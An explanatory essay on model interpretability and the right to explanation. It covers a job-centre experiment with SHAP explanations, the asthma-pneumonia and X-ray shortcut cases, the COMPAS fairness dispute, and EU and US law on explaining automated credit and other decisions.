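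Six job centres took part. At three of them, chosen at random, 79 counsellors saw the score, the rating and a SHAP explanation. At the other three, 77 counsellors saw only the score and the rating. The explanation listed the six features that had raised the risk most if the rating was high, the six that had lowered it most if the rating was low, and three of each if it was medium.

Wan and colleagues examined what happens when an explanation contradicts what a counsellor believes. They inferred counsellors' beliefs from the group without explanations, rather than asking for them, and used the LASSO to pick out the features that mattered. One regression showed which features went with a high rating from the model, and another showed which features led counsellors to raise or lower that rating. The two conflicted over college education, because the model tended to give graduates a higher risk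 rating and counsellors tended to lower it.

The main analysis covers 5,728 cases that the model rated as high risk. When college education wasn't among the six listed features, counsellors with explanations were about 3.5 percentage points less accurate than counsellors without them. When it was, they were about 14 points less accurate. The difference between those two figures, 10.4 points, is the study's main result. (The researchers could work out which features the other counsellors would have seen.)

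Most of the extra harm came from cases where counsellors replaced the model's rating. The regression implies these changes in accuracy from seeing an explanation, in percentage points:

| | Counsellor kept the high rating | Counsellor replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| College education not listed | −2.4 | +2.3 |
| College education listed | −7.3 | −19.2 |

These four figures are less reliable than the main result because explanations can change which ratings counsellors replace, so the cases in each cell may differ between the two groups.

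Still, the same regression gives a clue to what went wrong. Replacing a high rating was usually a mistake. Among counsellors without explanations, replaced ratings were about 43 points less accurate than kept ones. The gap was only 16 points when college education was one of the model's six main reasons, so these counsellors seem to have had some idea of which graduates would find work. Among counsellors who saw college education on the screen, the gap was about 28 points.

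Wan and colleagues explain this as *causal overattribution*. An explanation draws attention to a feature the counsellor disagrees about, and away from other things that matter, such as how the person lost their last job. The counsellor then gives the disputed feature too much weight.

*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), an earlier paper on the experiment, describes how a misreading could lead to this. If the screen lists "over 56" as a reason for a high rating, it describes what the model did, but a counsellor can easily take it to mean that being over 56 keeps people out of work. Similarly, a counsellor could read "college education" as a claim that a degree makes people unemployable. A counsellor who finds that absurd may reject the whole rating, even though the screen showed only six of the 95 features the model used.

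This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. A counsellor might reject the rating because they believe graduates tend to find work faster, without having any view about whether degrees cause this. The researchers could have separated the two beliefs by asking for advice as well as predictions, as in the experiment about Tom's salary.

The confidence ratings give the account some support. When college education was listed, counsellors who kept the high rating were about 0.17 points more confident than one would expect from seeing any explanation, and those who replaced it were about 0.16 points less confident. So the counsellors who replaced ratings had noticed a conflict and were uneasy about it, but still made worse decisions.

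The biggest weakness is that the study had only six job centres. For technical reasons, the researchers couldn't randomise individual counsellors, and there are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six. Even if explanations had no effect, the most extreme of those 20 splits would come up one time in 20, or two in 20 counting extreme results in either direction. The published p-value is below 0.001, but it seems to treat thousands of decisions from six offices as independent. Wan and colleagues argue that counsellors at the different centres are comparable, which may be true, but six offices are too few to show it very well.

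The researchers also used the group without explanations both to find the conflict and to provide the baseline for measuring its effect. They found only one conflicting feature, so the result might reflect something particular about graduates. The pandemic began halfway through the study, when a counsellor's experience of who finds work may have been a poor guide.

Wan and colleagues don't conclude that staff should defer to the model. The same conflict might have improved the counsellors' decisions if they had known something useful that the model didn't. An organisation can't tell in advance whether such a conflict will help or harm decisions, and the counsellors couldn't tell afterwards because nobody gave them feedback on their accuracy.

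### Asthma and pneumonia

In a 1990s project, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but the researchers distrusted it because another program, trained on the same records, had learned the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

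Rich Caruana and colleagues tell this story in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern, and worried that it had also learned others that the rules had not revealed. They decided the network was too risky to use on patients and chose a less accurate logistic regression instead.

In the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pairwise terms on the records of about 14,000 patients. Explainable boosting machines are models of this kind. The model was at least as accurate as a random forest. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease.

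Reading the model revealed the pattern, but explaining it took doctors who knew about the intensive care. Invented numbers show why even an accurate model would be dangerous here. Suppose 11 percent of patients without asthma die, and intensive care reduces the death rate for patients with asthma from 18 percent to 8 percent. The hospital's records contain only the 11 and 8 percent rates, so a model that predicts deaths correctly will rate asthma patients as safer than others. A doctor deciding whom to send home needs the death rate without intensive care, 18 percent, which isn't in the records.

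Doctors can easily repair an additive model partly by setting the contribution of asthma to zero after training, which leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Deleting asthma from the data before training might not work as well, because the model could pick up the same pattern from related features, such as a prescription for an inhaler. But even the repaired model would be wrong in this example, because it would treat asthma as harmless when the risk without intensive care is seven points higher. To correct that, the hospital would need evidence about asthma patients who didn't get intensive care.

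The case is good evidence that an interpretable model can help experts find a dangerous pattern, but it doesn't show how often they will. People tell the story because somebody noticed the problem, and nobody can count the dangerous patterns that looked reasonable and were left in a model.

### The word "portable" on an X-ray

The network that Rudin describes as relying on the word "portable" also predicted pneumonia, but from chest X-rays. John Zech and colleagues examined it in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). Hospitals use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department, so the word on the image is a real sign of illness. But it doesn't help a radiologist, because whoever ordered the portable machine already knew the patient was very ill.

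Zech and colleagues used heat maps, which are related to saliency maps. These highlighted the corners of images, where technicians put labels and metal markers. This would be weak evidence on its own, because such maps also highlight watermarks that a network doesn't rely on, but the researchers had other evidence that the network could learn where an image came from.

Researchers trained a model to predict pneumonia using images from two hospital systems. About 34 percent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A separate network could identify an image's source more than 99.9 percent of the time. The source alone is very useful for predicting pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without considering the patients' lungs, would give an AUC of about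 0.86.

The pneumonia network scored 0.93 on new images from the two hospital systems, but 0.82 on images from a third, in Indiana. The Indiana hospital could have discovered this drop without any explanation of how the network worked. The heat maps added a possible reason for it, which engineers could test by covering the labels on the images and running the network again.

The X-ray network and the pneumonia models both learned from records of decisions that hospital staff had already made, such as sending someone to intensive care or wheeling a machine to the bedside. Those decisions were informative because the staff knew something about the patient. If a hospital changed them because of a model's predictions, they would no longer indicate the same things about patients.

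### Race and a secret score

Outsiders couldn't inspect COMPAS, so in 2016 ProPublica tried to examine it from its outputs. In *Machine Bias*, Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. Their results included these:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
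| Arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated medium or high risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the middle two rows. Black defendants who were not rearrested were about twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company that owned COMPAS, replied that the last row was the right test. It argued that the score wasn't biased, because a medium or high score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. ProPublica answered that a score can be equally reliable in this sense and still produce more of the harmful errors for black defendants.

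Both calculations are right, and the disagreement is about what counts as fair. Let p be the share of a group that is arrested again, v the share of those rated medium or high who are arrested again, and m the share of those arrested again who had a low rating. The share of harmless people who get a medium or high rating is then

[p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − m)

If v is 60 percent and m is 40 percent for both groups, the formula and the rearrest rates in the table give 42 percent for black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. When rearrest rates differ, these figures can't all be equal across the groups unless the score predicts perfectly. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result soon after the dispute began.

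None of that depends on how COMPAS works. But ProPublica also fitted its own model to the scores, a logistic regression that used defendants' race, age, sex, criminal record and current charge, and whether they were later arrested again, to predict whether they would get a medium or high score. According to the regression, black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get such a score than white defendants who were otherwise similar.

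This surrogate model includes race, which COMPAS doesn't use directly, so the 45 percent figure is a trend in Rudin's sense. ProPublica stated in its article that the COMPAS questionnaire doesn't ask about race.

Rudin thinks even the trend may not be real. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker argue that ProPublica's regression made assumptions about age that don't fit COMPAS. For example, a score might depend only on age, falling by 0.2 points for each year. If a regression puts everyone from 25 to 45 in one group, and the black defendants in that group are four years younger on average than the others, their scores will be 0.8 points higher on average. The regression will show this gap as an effect of race, because it doesn't adjust for age differences within the group.

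The questionnaire also asks whether a person's parents went to jail and whether their friends have been arrested. If COMPAS uses those answers, two people of the same age with the same criminal record could get different scores for reasons closely connected with race. ProPublica's critics can't rule this out. The regression didn't include those answers, so it couldn't separate this explanation from the one about age. Northpointe could have settled the matter by publishing the formula, so the dispute is better evidence against secrecy than for either side's view of what COMPAS does with race.

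Secrecy also makes clerical mistakes harder to correct. Rudin warns about such mistakes in the COMPAS survey, which has 130 answers. If each answer had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 73 percent of questionnaires would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130). The average would be 1.3 mistakes per questionnaire. With the three pieces of information in the CORELS rule list, only about 3 percent would contain a mistake.

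The 1 percent is an assumption. If a few careless interviewers made most of the mistakes, a smaller share of questionnaires would contain any. Many mistakes wouldn't change the score, but a defendant can't tell which ones would. Rudin cites Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York who was denied parole after a wrong answer was used in his COMPAS score. He found the mistake but couldn't show how much it had affected the score, because the weights were secret. If the model had been a short list of rules, he could have corrected the answer and worked out the new result himself.

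### A refused phone contract

Companies that refuse credit can't always keep their reasons secret. Rudin complained in 2018 that European data protection law didn't make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate. The EU's Court of Justice has since answered part of that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment found she wasn't creditworthy. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

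CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should get the mathematical formula, her own value for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated with the same rule, so that she could check the agency's answer.

The Court of Justice held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. If the agency thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the court or the data protection authority, which decides how much CK may see.

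The words "actually applied" come close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. The agency also had to explain why its real assessment differed from the one it had described to CK. The judgment doesn't mention SHAP or LIME, but a lender that gives applicants reasons drawn from a surrogate model could have trouble showing that they describe what it actually applied. The first lender's rule would probably meet that standard easily. An explainable boosting machine with 50 curves is as accurate a record of the decision as the rule, but the lender would still have to explain it in words the applicant could follow.

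The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like Wachter and colleagues' example of the £45,000 income.

It needn't be useful advice, though. The expert listed CK's date of birth, address and sex among the data the agency had processed. If the agency truthfully told her that she would have passed at a different address, she could move to improve her score. But moving wouldn't make her any more able to pay €10 a month, and could easily make her less able.

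The Court had a different aim. It said that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. A reason can serve that purpose even if nobody could follow it as advice. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of an applicant who learns that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had been 50 or younger. This is useless as advice, but it could be valuable evidence in a complaint about age discrimination.

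Górski thinks technical explanations often fail even at this, because they describe how a system reached its result without showing that the result was legally justified. He therefore wants the right to an explanation to include a justification. That would give the applicant something to contest, but a lender could justify a refusal by showing that a feature predicts default, without showing that changing that feature would help anyone repay.

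### The right to an explanation in the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It covers systems that the Act lists as high-risk, in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. People can use this right if a decision based on such a system has legal or similarly serious effects on them that they believe harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must allow people to challenge decisions. The Court of Justice found the same aim in the GDPR.

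It is hard to say when this right starts. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems, and most of the related duties, to 2 December 2027 for the systems that Article 86 covers. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* shows no change to it, so the right has formally applied since August 2026.

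However, a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the rules on classification apply. Under the amending regulation, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A literal reading could therefore leave many people without an explanation under Article 86 well after December 2027.

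Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. Górski argues that the new Consumer Credit Directive provides one for credit scoring, so a refused borrower may not need Article 86. Under the directive, if a lender uses automated processing to assess a borrower's creditworthiness, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision. The directive requires member states to apply their new rules from 20 November 2026. Neither Article 86 nor the directive requires the lender to say what would make the borrower more likely to repay.

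### American refusal letters

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific, principal reasons. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

When Congress extended this duty in the 1970s, it hoped that people would learn from the letters. In a 1976 report, a Senate committee said it expected refused applicants to find out where their credit standing was deficient. Applicants today still have reason to read the letter as advice, because it arrives just after a refusal and lists what counted against them.

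When a lender uses a scoring system and denies credit, the official commentary on Regulation B says the reasons it gives must be factors that the system actually scored, and it can't leave out a principal one. The lender must give the true reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repayment. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

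The commentary also allows different ways of choosing the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. This choice can change which reasons appear in the letter, just as changing the comparison point earlier moved late payments ahead of debt. Two lenders with identical models could therefore give the same person different main reasons, and both could comply with the rule.

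A lender can therefore give a reason that satisfies Regulation B without telling the applicant how to get a better score. An applicant given the kind of counterfactual the Court of Justice suggested would at least learn what would have changed the result, although the lender may have replaced the model by the time they apply again. None of these laws requires evidence that acting on the reason would improve an applicant's ability to repay.

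Acting on the reason given for a credit denial sometimes improves an applicant's finances. A common reason in American credit denial letters is that the applicant's card balances are too high compared with their credit limits. One applicant might respond by paying off part of the debt, which would lower their interest payments and leave them more money each month. Another might ask the bank for a higher limit, as in Lipton's example, and get a better score while owing as much as before.
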